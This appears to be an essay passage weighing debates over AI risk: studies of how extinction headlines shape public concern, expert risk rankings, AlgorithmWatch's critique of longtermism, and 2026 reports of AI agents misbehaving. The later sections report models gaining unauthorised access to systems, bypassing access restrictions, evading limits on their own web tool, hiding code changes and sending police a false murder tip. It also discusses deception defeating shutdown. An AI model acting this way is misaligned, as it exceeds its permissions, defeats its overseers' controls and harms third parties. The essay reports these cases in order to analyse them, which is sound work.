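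Experiments can at least test how reading about AI affects people's views of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

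Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall, and it remained higher than concern about extinction when people judged what AI could do and what was likely to happen. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

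This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which readers who worry about killer AI stop worrying about biased AI. But rating scales let people worry about everything at once, whereas a ministry with one AI team or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which harms to prioritize. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, interprets the experiments similarly, as leaving open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

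The evidence on institutions is thinner. Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access, but we can't tell from it which bill on present harms the Senate would otherwise have taken up.

Experts do not seem fixated on extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). "Dangerous capabilities" tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality.

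### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch take long-term risks seriously, but they object to making AGI the sole focus of policy. Once people treat its arrival as a given, they say, the only remaining question is how to align it, and citizens no longer get to ask which systems they want. They also think the mathematics favours whatever is easy to count, because people can put a figure on trillions of future lives but have no good way to include dignity or justice in the calculation.

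Their sharpest charge is that longtermism can justify dismissing the human rights of people alive today as unimportant by comparison. This overstates the position of Greaves and MacAskill, who allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. Their argument is mainly about where to give money and which career to choose. The charge is fairer for budgets, because an office that investigates discrimination by algorithms will nearly always lose funding to work on preventing extinction if the two are compared by expected lives saved.

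AlgorithmWatch also gives longtermists a reason to care about present harms. It argues that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that weakened democracies may fail to coordinate with other countries, which may leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI. They suspect it gets less attention because it is harder to model, but admit that this needs research. If they are right about this path, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, and people don't always have to choose between the two.

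### How speculative the danger still is

Critics often call the danger from AI speculative, which in 2026 is much less true of some parts of the argument than of others. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

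Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. It describes cases in which the company's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier security incidents. In one case, the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Fortune, "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...", October 2026).

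These incidents bear on two other popular arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine. One is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so we should work on those failings rather than on superintelligence. The July incident partly supports this, since an ordinary mix-up between two organisations connected the models to the internet. But people will keep making such mistakes, and the damage that follows depends on what the system does with the opportunity.

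The other argument is that humans will have plenty of chances to step in. In 2016, Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice if a computer was trying to wipe them out, and would turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could deceive or outmanoeuvre anyone who tried, but this assumes abilities that sceptics doubt. A more modest reply is that it took about two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip, which involved no superintelligence.

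None of this comes close to showing that AI will cause extinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usefulness of power for almost any goal does not show that a capable AI will seek it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The catastrophe argument requires AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. In Thorstad's view, no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal comes close to that.

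Part of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. An answer in a chat window is little evidence of what an agent with tools will do during a task. His main point still holds, because dodging a download limit falls far short of seizing control of a civilisation. Anthropic makes similarly modest claims for its case studies of agents that alter records or hide changes to code, which it presents as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models".

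It is therefore no longer speculative to say that AI agents sometimes break out of the limits their developers set, though it is still speculative that they will come to want power over us, or would be able to take and keep it. Rules that make companies find and report such incidents quickly would help whether or not that happens, because the incidents already cause harm, such as the false murder tip that the Philadelphia police had to deal with.
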